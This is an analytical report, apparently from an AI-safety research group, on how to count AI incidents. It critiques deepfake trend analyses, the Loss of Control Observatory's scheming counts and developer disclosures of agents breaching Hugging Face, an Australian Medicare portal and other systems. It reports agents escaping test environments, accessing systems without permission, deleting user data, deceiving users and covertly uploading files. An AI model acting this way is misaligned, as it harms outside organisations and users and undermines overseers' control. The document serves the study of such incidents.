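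They suggest having experts interpret the incidents instead. When they excluded Teslas and read the remaining reports, they could identify Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. This is a sensible use of the database, but they had also analysed the mandatory reports, so it doesn't show what a panel of experts would have concluded without those reports.

### Did deepfakes change in March 2022?

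Nobody has to report deepfakes, so there is no official series to compare the database with. Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effects of use and publicity from a count of 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Their proxy for use was the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star's weight halving every 24 months. Their proxy for publicity was Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for breaks in the part of the count that neither proxy nor a smooth trend explained.

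They found a break in March 2022, followed by 43 months at an average of 0.43 standard deviations above the mean. They describe this as an irreversible shift that coincided with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But Roop was released in May 2023 and FaceFusion that August, both more than a year after the break.

The date of the break also depends on a setting that controls how readily the algorithm divides the series. With a lower setting, the researchers got five periods:

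| Period | Months | Average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017–June 2020 | 40 | −0.05 |
| July 2020–September 2021 | 15 | −1.01 |
| October 2021–December 2022 | 15 | −0.05 |
| January 2023–January 2025 | 25 | +0.69 |
| February–September 2025 | 8 | +0.05 |

In this version, the rise begins in January 2023, when the raw count also surged, and the period that includes most of 2022 has the same average as 2017–2020. The last eight months are back near the mean. The 43 months of elevated risk are therefore an average of a high period and the lower ones before and after it. The researchers prefer the version with the 2022 break because it appeared at half of the settings they tried, but that stability doesn't make the date right. As with the cars, the break dates are multiples of five months apart, so the algorithm could probably place breaks only at dates such as March 2022,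 August 2022 and January 2023.

Neither adjustment is reliable. People can star a repository without using the tool, and the eight repositories don't include commercial apps. Searches for "deepfake" rise partly because of real incidents, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, so correcting for searches can remove some of the harm being measured. Recorded deepfake incidents became far more common from 2023 on, but we can't tell from these data whether each use of a deepfake tool became more harmful.

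The researchers also credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a large reduction in deepfake risk. At the time, the database was recording about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month. At that rate, six months will bring 1.2 incidents on average, and 30% of six-month periods will have none, even without a new policy.

### How much a small count can show

When no incidents have occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 tasks without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tasks without one. An agent that performs a million tasks a day could then cause 1,000 incidents a day.

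The rule of three needs a known n and a reliable way of noticing incidents. If only 1% of incidents enter the record, 3,000 tasks without a recorded incident give an upper bound on the incident rate of about 10% instead of 0.1%. An empty category in a public database gives no bound, because nobody knows how many opportunities there were for an incident.

For counts above zero, the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events, gives the range of long-run averages that fit the observed number:

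| Observed incidents | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Three incidents in a year could thus come from a process that averages fewer than one or nearly nine.

Chance can easily explain a doubling from 4 incidents to 8 from one year to the next. If the rate hasn't changed, each of the 12 incidents is equally likely to fall in either year, like 12 tosses of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 happens 39% of the time. Starting from 4, the count would have to reach 13 before the probability of so uneven a split fell below 5%. A doubling from 40 to 80 would be very hard to explain by chance.

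Real incidents are not fully independent, because one story can inspire imitators or send journalists looking for similar cases. In Abraham and colleagues' deepfake data, the variance was 1.85 times what a Poisson model predicts, so intervals should be about a third wider than the model gives. Testing many categories can also produce false positives. MIT's tracker sorts incidents into 24 subcategories, and if an analyst tests each one for a change at the 5% level, about one will seem to have changed in a year when none did.

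### Estimating the missing cases from two databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many of the second catch have marks. This method, capture–recapture, can also estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed:

**estimated total = incidents in A × incidents in B ÷ incidents in both**

If database A has 60 incidents, database B has 50 and 20 are in both, A contains 40% of B's incidents. If A also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. Together the databases contain 90 different incidents, so 60 are missing from both.

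Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases assumes that being in one doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. This is almost certainly false for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because both depend on the news. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 200. If each database independently finds half of those 200, each has 100 and they share about 50. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 200, which misses the 800 incidents the press didn't cover.

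Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the analyst recognises only 10 of the 20 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate doubles to 300. When the overlap is small, a single match can also change the estimate substantially. The two databases had six and three chatbot self-harm cases for 2025, so the estimated total would be 6 if all three were shared, 9 if two were, and 18 if only one was.

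A source that doesn't depend on journalists would help more than another news database. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, though lawsuits attract press coverage too. A random survey of users would be more independent, but researchers would need to be able to match the answers to recorded incidents.

### What incident counts are good for

One genuine case is enough to prove that a harm can happen. Williams and Scurrell cite a finance employee who transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video meeting with deepfaked colleagues. But somebody has to check that the case is real, and the OECD says it doesn't independently verify the news reports in its monitor.

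Before using a count as a lower bound, the analyst has to remove duplicates and entries in which nobody came to harm. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database matched 12 entries for 2025, three of which described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. The remaining count is a minimum for the number of incidents, but the additional damage may be smaller, as with the deleted databases.

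Incident reports are probably most useful to engineers, who can learn how a failure happened without knowing how common it is. McGregor's examples include a camera system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, and face swaps that got past a financial service's identity check. Each suggests something specific to test. But nobody can pass the lesson on to the developer if the developer is unknown. Booth reports that this was the case in more than a third of incidents since 2023, often because reports of a scam mention the platform that carried it but not the tool that made it.

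A sudden rise in incidents, like a jump in weekly infections, is a reason to find out whether use, reporting or danger has changed. Press coverage of Cruise in October 2023 gave a misleading picture of how many collisions the company had, but it rightly drew attention to a serious failure. The absence of a rise is much less informative. California received collision reports in every month for which the AI Incident Database had no driverless-car incident.

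## Counting loss-of-control incidents from public posts

Someone whose AI agent deletes the wrong files is more likely to complain on social media than to end up in a newspaper. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for these complaints on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research group in London, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory counted about 300 incidents for July 2026, which the OECD's news-based monitor logged as a single entry.

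Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the prototype and applied it to posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or users intend. But they count all "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can count.

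### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Step | What is left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Posts with an AI term, a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and an image or shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Screening | Posts that might describe an AI system misbehaving | 183,420 |
| Scoring | Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Merging | Separate incidents | 698 |

The search used more than 1,000 keywords, from "exfiltrate" to "problem", so most of the results were irrelevant. A cheap language model then screened them and removed 94.6%, even though it was instructed to keep doubtful posts.

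A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9. A 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and scheming or related behaviour had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. A post could still get a 5 if the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were some doubts about credibility. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. Claude's instructions were to give 0 to any post without a transcript, to choose the lower score when undecided between two, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

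The last step merges posts about the same event. A single story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, apparently with Claude's help, since they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for "manual review".

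Some duplicates survived the review, which counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five separate incidents. The researchers' notes describe one of these posts as a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two as later reports of events already on the list. The earliest of the five seems to concern a database deletion that the press covered in July 2025, three months before the study began. The Observatory dates incidents by when the post appeared, so it can count old events as new ones. A few errors like these would hardly change the total of 698.

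### A baseline made from other posts

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a rise from 2.0 to 10.0 a day. The rise is far too large and consistent to be due to chance. If you pick one day from each period at random, the later day has more incidents about 99% of the time.

To allow for growth in posting about AI, the researchers used two comparator series from the same platform. The expected number is what the last period would have had if incidents had grown only as fast as the comparator:

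| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth | Expected incidents | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times | | |
| Screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times | 112 | 207 |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times | 82 | 237 |

(An appendix gives 1.39 for the growth in negative posts, which would make the expected number about 90.)

They also fitted a regression to the daily counts. With time as the only predictor, the coefficient was 0.013 a day, or growth of about 47% a month. When they controlled for both comparators, it fell to 0.008 a day, which is about 27% a month, or a 2.6-fold rise between the two periods. The data support their conclusion that general growth in discussion of AI doesn't explain the increase.

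But the comparators can't correct for growth in the use of agents. Most of the incidents the researchers describe involve agents that write code, manage files or handle accounts, while the comparators cover complaints about AI of every kind. Suppose that 90 of every 100 screened posts in the first period were about ordinary chatbots and 10 were about agents. If posts about chatbots then grew by 35% and the use of agents grew fivefold, with no agent becoming more likely to misbehave, there would be 121.5 posts about chatbots and 50 about agents. Screened posts would have grown by a factor of 1.7 and incidents by a factor of five, almost exactly what the Observatory found.

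That scenario is plausible. OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal agents, came out in November 2025, and the researchers list several new models for agents released between then and March. The 88 days between the two periods had 314 incidents, or 3.6 a day, so most of the increase came late, as the newest of these tools were spreading. The researchers acknowledge that wider use of agents, more intensive use or changes in reporting could explain the increase, and that their method can't reliably track how prone models are to scheme.

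The comparison could also understate the harm. The number of screened posts, like the number of searches for "deepfake", rises partly because of real incidents, so correcting for it can remove some of the harm from the estimate.

A better comparator would be the number of posts that show an agent at work for any reason, including praise. That number would grow as people who post on X use agents more, and a similar search of X could collect it.

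### How many of the 698 are real?

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with the experts' consensus, which was normally the average of their two scores. Claude did about as well as another human would have, since a third expert as reliable as the first two would be expected to reach about 0.76 with the consensus. The researchers describe Claude's result as exceeding agreement between humans, but an average is easier to agree with than one person because averaging cancels out some of each expert's error.

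The researchers also didn't choose the 52 posts at random. They picked examples of each kind of behaviour, along with posts they thought showed none. In actual use, only about one screened post in 200 qualifies, so even a low false-positive rate matters. A rate of 0.2% would produce about 367 false reports from the 183,420 screened posts, or 41% of the 895.

The test is too small to rule this out. If half of the 52 posts were irrelevant and Claude scored all 26 below 5, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 11%. To show that the rate was below 0.2%, someone would have to check about 1,500 irrelevant posts and find no errors.

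False positives would make the total too high, but they don't easily explain the rise. If a constant 0.2% of screened posts were false positives, there would be 62 in the first period and 107 in the last. Ignoring duplicates, real incidents would then have risen from 3 to 212, a much larger proportional increase than the total shows. False positives could explain the whole rise only if their rate had roughly tripled.

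This could happen if the posts themselves changed. As more people use agents, more of them post screenshots of an agent doing something destructive by mistake, and such a mistake can look deliberate. Borderline cases make up most of the count:

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

If Claude's scores were one point too high, 182 incidents would remain, about a quarter of the total. The researchers give the scores only for all five months combined, so nobody else can check whether incidents that scored 6 or more also rose fivefold. If they did, a drift in how Claude scored borderline posts would be a much less likely explanation for the overall rise.

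The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 as the scoring model after comparing it with other models, including one released in March 2026, so the same model seems to have scored both the October and the March posts.

### Error or intent

The hardest judgement is whether an agent pursued a different goal or just misunderstood what the user wanted. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, a screenshot looks much the same in both cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their scoring rules favour the ordinary explanation. They also concede that the most serious harms in their data are hard to attribute to scheming, and that misunderstood instructions could explain several of them. In one case, a stranger tricked an agent into sending him about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. The harm was real, but the agent had no evident goal of its own.

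Some of the evidence is a model's written reasoning, such as a statement that it should conceal something from the user. The researchers warn that this text may not reflect the process that produced the model's behaviour, and that cases which rely on it need extra caution. They haven't yet counted those cases.

Screenshots can also be fake. The researchers filter out jokes, scams and advertising, and accept that some inauthentic reports will get through. They compare their data with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines and nobody can verify every report. This is a fair defence of collecting unverified reports, but a drug regulator can compare Yellow Card reports with the number of prescriptions, and the Observatory has no equivalent figure for agents.

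The researchers cite earlier critics who objected that laboratory studies of scheming relied on anecdotes and on scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. The Observatory addresses the second objection, since most of its cases arose in ordinary use. It only partly addresses the first, because a large collection of posts is still a collection of anecdotes. The researchers see its main scientific use as suggesting hypotheses to test in experiments.

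They also argue that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users never post, some can't share their employer's transcripts, and the search covers only X. This is probably right, but the undercount distorts the trend only if the share of incidents posted on X changes.

### The summer figures

The Observatory published new figures on 28 August 2026. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, it recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, an increase of 94%. But June is a day shorter than July, and it was an unusually quiet month to compare with:

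| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November–8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July–7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The rate nearly doubled from June to July. That increase is too large to be chance, but it brought the rate back to almost exactly what it was in February and March.

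The 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August were a record. The previous peak, 10.5 a day in March, is equivalent to 315 over 30 days. The difference of 23 is smaller than its standard deviation of about 26, so chance could easily explain it. But the count seems to have been rising at the end of the period. The 30-day total is 32 higher than July's, so the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July.

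The low figure for June is harder to explain than the high one for July. If the count mainly reflected how much people used agents, it should have kept growing through the spring, unless use fell by about half. If it reflected how agents behave, agents would have had to become about twice as safe by June and then lose all of that improvement within weeks. Changes in what people post, or in how the Observatory collects posts, seem more likely to produce a fall and a rise of this size, though new models might account for some of it.

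Increased attention is an obvious possible explanation for the rise in July. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face was in the news that month and may have made users more willing to post about their own agents. The number of screened posts in June and July would help to test this. If it nearly doubled, as the incident count did, little of the rise would be left to explain. The press accounts of the August figures don't include either comparator series.

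### Did the counting rule change?

In March the researchers counted "scheming-related incidents", and by August the Observatory was reporting "loss-of-control incidents". Although the name changed, the definition seems to have stayed the same. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) defines an incident as a case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or behaviour related to scheming, which is nearly word for word the definition in the original paper.

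Even with the same definition, the count could change if the Observatory used a different search, scoring model or method of merging duplicates, and the press accounts don't establish whether any of these stayed the same. Most accounts say that the Observatory relies on users' posts on X, but The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей* says that it also counted reports by companies. If the Observatory added company disclosures after March, the summer figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

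The period covered by the total is also unclear. Sina reports 1,664 incidents up to 9 August, and its headline places them all in 2026, but the text gives no starting date. Eastern Eye and The Insider also give about 1,600 for 2026. Reported start dates for the Observatory differ too. Sina gives February 2026, while The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) says monitoring began in November, and the published data go back to October.

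If the 1,664 incidents include everything since October, subtracting the original 698 leaves 966 for the 150 days after 12 March, or 6.4 a day. If the count starts on 1 January, it excludes some of the 698, so more than 966 incidents came after 12 March. The average for those 150 days would then be at most about 9.0 a day, assuming every incident between the study's first and last periods happened in 2025. Either way, the average since mid-March is below the 10.0 a day of February and March. So if the counting rule stayed the same, the fivefold growth of the first five months didn't continue.

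The Observatory also found that the share of more serious incidents had risen, especially for deception and misalignment, according to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). This rise would matter more than the count, because a change in how many people post wouldn't by itself make the average case worse. But the main score combines the severity of the behaviour with the strength of the evidence, so it would also rise if users posted clearer screenshots. Claude rates misalignment, covertness and harm separately, but the 52-post test covered only the main score. Before relying on the finding, an analyst would need to know which rating it uses and how well that rating agrees with experts.

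No count for a later month seems to have come out since August, so it isn't known whether the rise at the start of that month lasted.

### What counts as losing control

The new name makes the incidents sound more serious than the definition does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe loss of control as an AI system operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. By that standard, few if any of the 698 incidents would count. They found no catastrophic incidents and say most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. For example, an Australian gym-goer's agent removed another member from a class waiting list so that its user could have the place. The user didn't know what the agent was doing, but he could have switched it off.

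Other groups grade loss of control instead of treating it as one category. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, separates it into three degrees, named deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It places events on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Most of the Observatory's incidents would probably be deviations, since they affected one user or company and stopped when somebody intervened. A few, such as a permanent loss of years of data, are more severe for the victim but still affect few people. The Observatory's score can't replace Apollo's degrees, because a well-documented trivial incident can get a 6 while a disaster without a transcript should get a 0. To compare the two, someone would have to re-rate each incident by how many people it affected and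 how hard the harm was to stop.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses five warning levels that depend partly on where people have seen the behaviour. At level 1, signs of loss of control appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. A single genuine case from the Observatory is enough to rule out level 1, so a false-positive rate of 40% would not change that conclusion.

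What counts as loss of control is still disputed. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue for rethinking the concept, including what it means to have control. The definition affects the count, because if a user gives an agent full access to a computer and doesn't say what to leave alone, it isn't obvious that he has lost any control when the agent deletes something he wanted. A strict rule would count an incident only if the agent overrode an instruction or restriction. This would exclude many cases that may be simple misunderstandings, and would probably make reviewers agree more often.

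### Data that would settle the trend

The most useful missing figure is how much people used agents each month, measured in agent-hours or tasks. Suppose the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts measures how much more willing people became to post. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise in incidents by 1.7 then leaves a 2.9-fold rise to be explained by changes in use and behaviour together. If agent-hours also grew 2.9-fold, agents were no more likely to misbehave per hour in March than in October. If agent-hours grew sixfold, the rate roughly halved. Developers have these figures for their own products, but use of a framework like OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers, would be harder to measure.

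The Observatory could run the same search every month and publish the number of posts at each stage. A fixed search becomes outdated because new products have new names. When the researchers add terms, they could run both the old and new searches for a month and use the ratio of the two counts to connect the series.

The same approach works when a new model replaces Claude Opus 4.6 as the scorer. Automated classification is a problem for other incident counts too, which is why MIT's AI Incident Tracker has compared eight language models with expert reviewers. The most informative check for the Observatory would take little work. Experts could read all 65 incidents from the first period and a random 65 from the last, without seeing the dates. If they accepted 60 of the early incidents but only 40 of the late ones, the rise would shrink from 4.9 times to about 3.3 times.

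**Developers' logs.** Developers could find incidents in their logs that nobody posts about. If a developer found 10,000 incidents in both June and July, while posts about its product rose from 100 to 200, then the behaviour hadn't changed and users had become twice as likely to post. The developer would have to apply the Observatory's definition of an incident, and outsiders would need some way to check the figures, since the developer has an interest in a low count.

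According to Arab48, Shaffer Shane has called on companies to report minor incidents and near misses as well as serious incidents, and the Observatory wants the UK government to require companies to detect and report serious ones. Logs would still miss some cases. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. This is a particular problem for covert behaviour, because an agent that hides its actions well won't appear in users' screenshots or developers' lists of incidents.

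## Counting serious loss-of-control incidents disclosed by developers and testers

The most serious loss-of-control incidents of 2026 happened while AI companies were training or testing agents. Unlike the incidents people posted on X, these became public through the companies, the victims or outside researchers, sometimes months later. There are few enough of them to date each one individually.

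The table covers cases in which an agent got into or altered an outside organisation's system without permission:

| Case | Happened | Developer knew | Victim told | Public | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| OpenAI: a German-language wiki | from mid-May | weeks before publication | – | September | about four months |
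| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | about 20 July | noticed it first | 16 July | 5 days from the start |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company says only that the earliest incidents date to April, so the lag could be anywhere from 91 to 120 days.

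The Hugging Face attack has two disclosure dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, but the company didn't yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. thezvi's blog post *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* could date OpenAI's discovery only to between 18 and 20 July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later said it went public "the very next day" after it started working with Hugging Face, which points to a discovery on 20 July.

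According to the same article, outside researchers in the wiki case documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a coding site. OpenAI had known about the case for weeks and had decided not to publish it because it seemed similar to ones the company had already shared.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline of the breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, based on emails that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI took 54 days to find and log the breach and another 29 to email the agency responsible, a total of 83. (Counting from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email gives 84, but that mixes two time zones.) The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first dealt with it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's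 office. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister announced the breach on 24 September, and that Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too. It gives no dates for those incidents, so neither company is in the table.

Two later batches of OpenAI reports are also missing from it. The company published six cases in mid-September, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published on 16 October, reports another four, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

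### The spring as it looked in June, July and September

Suppose an analyst had counted the cases in the table at three different times, with each row as one case:

| Data vintage | Cases that began in April–June | Cases that began in July |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 0 | |
| 31 July | 1 | 1 |
| 30 September | 3 | 1 |

At the end of June, no serious incidents from the spring had been disclosed. Correcting for the reporting lag would not have helped, because the correction divides the count by the share of incidents reported so far, and zero divided by any share is still zero. At the end of July, there was one disclosed incident from the three months of spring and one from July, so the monthly rate seemed to have tripled. By the end of September, the spring count had reached three, or one a month, and the apparent rise had disappeared.

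Four cases are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the count as of September isn't final. OpenAI's October disclosures may add more spring cases, and the July count may also rise.

The figures also depend on counting Anthropic's disclosure as one case, although it describes three incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places them between April and July. If the incidents were counted separately, the spring total would be one to three at the end of July and three to five at the end of September.

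Including less serious cases would raise the later count further. OpenAI published six cases in September, at least three of which it had discovered on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge so that it could cite the file in its answer. Almost four months of the delay in publishing these cases therefore came after OpenAI had discovered them.

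The lag also depends on which date counts as the start of an incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Counting from the agents' first misbehaviour puts the incident in May, with a lag of more than two months, while counting from their entry into Hugging Face's systems puts it in July, with a lag of five days. The July date is better for a count of harm to outsiders, because nobody at Hugging Face had been harmed before then.

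### Searches that began in July

Searches prompted by the Hugging Face attack uncovered two of the four cases. Anthropic began reviewing its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified all three of its incidents by the next day. The two victims it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI found the Australian activity in mid-August during a similar review (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). Australia's government hadn't detected the breach either.

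So the summer cluster at least partly reflects when the cases were detected. Two of the four cases were published in July and two in September, but they began one a month from April to July. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the April and June cases might still be unknown.

This doesn't rule out a real change in behaviour. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, and the earliest incident it found is from April 2026. If the runs it reviewed were spread evenly over that whole period, about a fifth would have taken place from April 2026 onwards. With a constant risk per run, the chance of all three incidents falling in that fifth would be about 1%. But Anthropic has added more tests over time, and it doesn't give dates for the 141,006 runs it reviewed. If half of them took place from April onwards, the chance is one in eight, which is weak evidence of a change. Anthropic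 could largely answer the question by publishing the number of reviewed runs for each month.

OpenAI's search isn't finished. As of 25 September, it had notified "dozens" of third parties about unwanted activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. By early October the number was over 100, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, and the company expected to need months to go through about 50 petabytes of data. The increase from dozens to more than 100 reflects OpenAI's progress in notifying third parties, so it can't be used to infer how agents behaved that week.

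Scaling up the count so far could overstate the total, because reviewers may have started with the runs most likely to have caused trouble. If 100 organisations came from the first 20% of the data, the full data might contain fewer than 500. OpenAI could estimate the total long before it finished the review by checking a random sample of the remaining runs.

A search can also miss events that fall outside its scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to analyse the Hugging Face attack independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Their report therefore can't independently confirm that there were no incidents in other weeks.

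OpenAI has also changed how it publishes its findings. It used to collect several cases before reporting them, but according to Financial Express it now intends to publish each one promptly, even if it hasn't fully fixed the problem. If the company found one case every month, a chart by publication date might show five empty months and then six cases at once under the old practice, followed by one case a month under the new one. Incidents would appear to fall from six to one in the month after the last batch, even though the company was still finding one a month.

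### One attack, 700 agents or 15 systems

The total also depends on what the analyst counts:

| Unit | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, as the developer counts them | 1 | 3 |
| Agents or test runs involved | about 700 agents | 6 runs |
| Organisations whose infrastructure the models breached | 1 | 3 |
| Other accounts or systems affected | 4 accounts | up to 15 systems |
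| Entries in the OECD's monitor | at least 3 | at least 2 |

The number of agents comes from METR, as reported in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Four of Anthropic's six runs were against the same organisation, and Anthropic counts those four as one incident. In another Anthropic incident, harmful code ran on 15 systems. One of these belonged to a security company that Anthropic counts among the three victims, so the figures for organisations and systems overlap.

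The Hugging Face attack makes up a quarter of the combined total if each incident is counted once. If each agent and each test run is counted separately, the attack makes up 99% of the total, and any chart of the year would show a single spike in July.

Counting agents also makes the result look far more certain than it is. If 700 agents had acted independently, chance would move the number by only about 26 (the square root of 700). But these agents shared information and joined the same attack, so they are closer to one event than to 700. The relevant count for estimating how often such attacks happen is one, which is consistent with a very wide range of long-run averages. The number of agents is useful for describing the attack's size.

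Organisations are probably the best unit for measuring harm to outsiders, but even they aren't easy to count. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) puts the number of breached platforms at five. OpenAI reports that its models compromised Hugging Face's platform and used one account on each of four other services, where it saw no wider effect. An analyst could defend reporting one breached platform or five affected services, but not five breached platforms.

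The OECD's monitor first logged the attack on 21 July, as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), and added the entry about five platforms a week later. A third entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), is dated 23 August and combines the attack with the cases from Meta and Anthropic. So the attack appears in at least three entries, one of which covers incidents from three companies. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the attack, dated 11 July, with 12 reports attached, which a reader could easily mistake for 12 incidents.

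OpenAI's Australian activity could count as one case or four, because the company's statement, according to IT-Online, lists four government bodies. At Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, a model gained non-public access and retrieved internal files. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the material agents downloaded appears to have been public. A count of breaches should exclude unsuccessful attempts, though they matter for studying how agents behave.

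Adding these four bodies to the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified would probably count the four twice. OpenAI generally withholds the names, so nobody outside the company can check which published cases its total includes.

### Tests, ordinary use and the harm on record

All four cases in the table come from training or evaluation. In at least three, the models lacked some of the safeguards that public versions have. The Observatory's incidents mostly come from ordinary use, so if the two counts were added, the total would describe neither setting.

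Tests have the advantage that somebody knows how many were run. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about 2 per 100,000. With only three incidents, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. This rate is a poor guide to the risk to ordinary users. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and ordinary users rarely ask an agent to attack a computer system, as these tests did.

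Anthropic's rate can't be compared with OpenAI's either. Anthropic counted only cybersecurity tests with a possible route to the internet. OpenAI's review, which is incomplete, covers "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and these include routine training on all kinds of tasks. Dividing a billion runs by the 100 organisations notified gives one organisation per 10 million runs, against one incident per 47,000 runs for Anthropic, which would make Anthropic's models look at least 200 times as dangerous.

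A test can do real damage, so a dataset needs to record whether an incident happened during a test separately from whether it caused harm. The recorded damage in these cases is mostly access to data, stolen credentials (such as passwords) and the work of investigating and cleaning up. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent had seen any Australian's medical records.

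The potential harm was much larger, but it shouldn't enter a count of actual harm. If the same agent had reached a portal that held patient histories, the breach could have affected millions of people. That possibility is a good reason to investigate, and an analyst could record it as a near miss or give it a separate severity rating.

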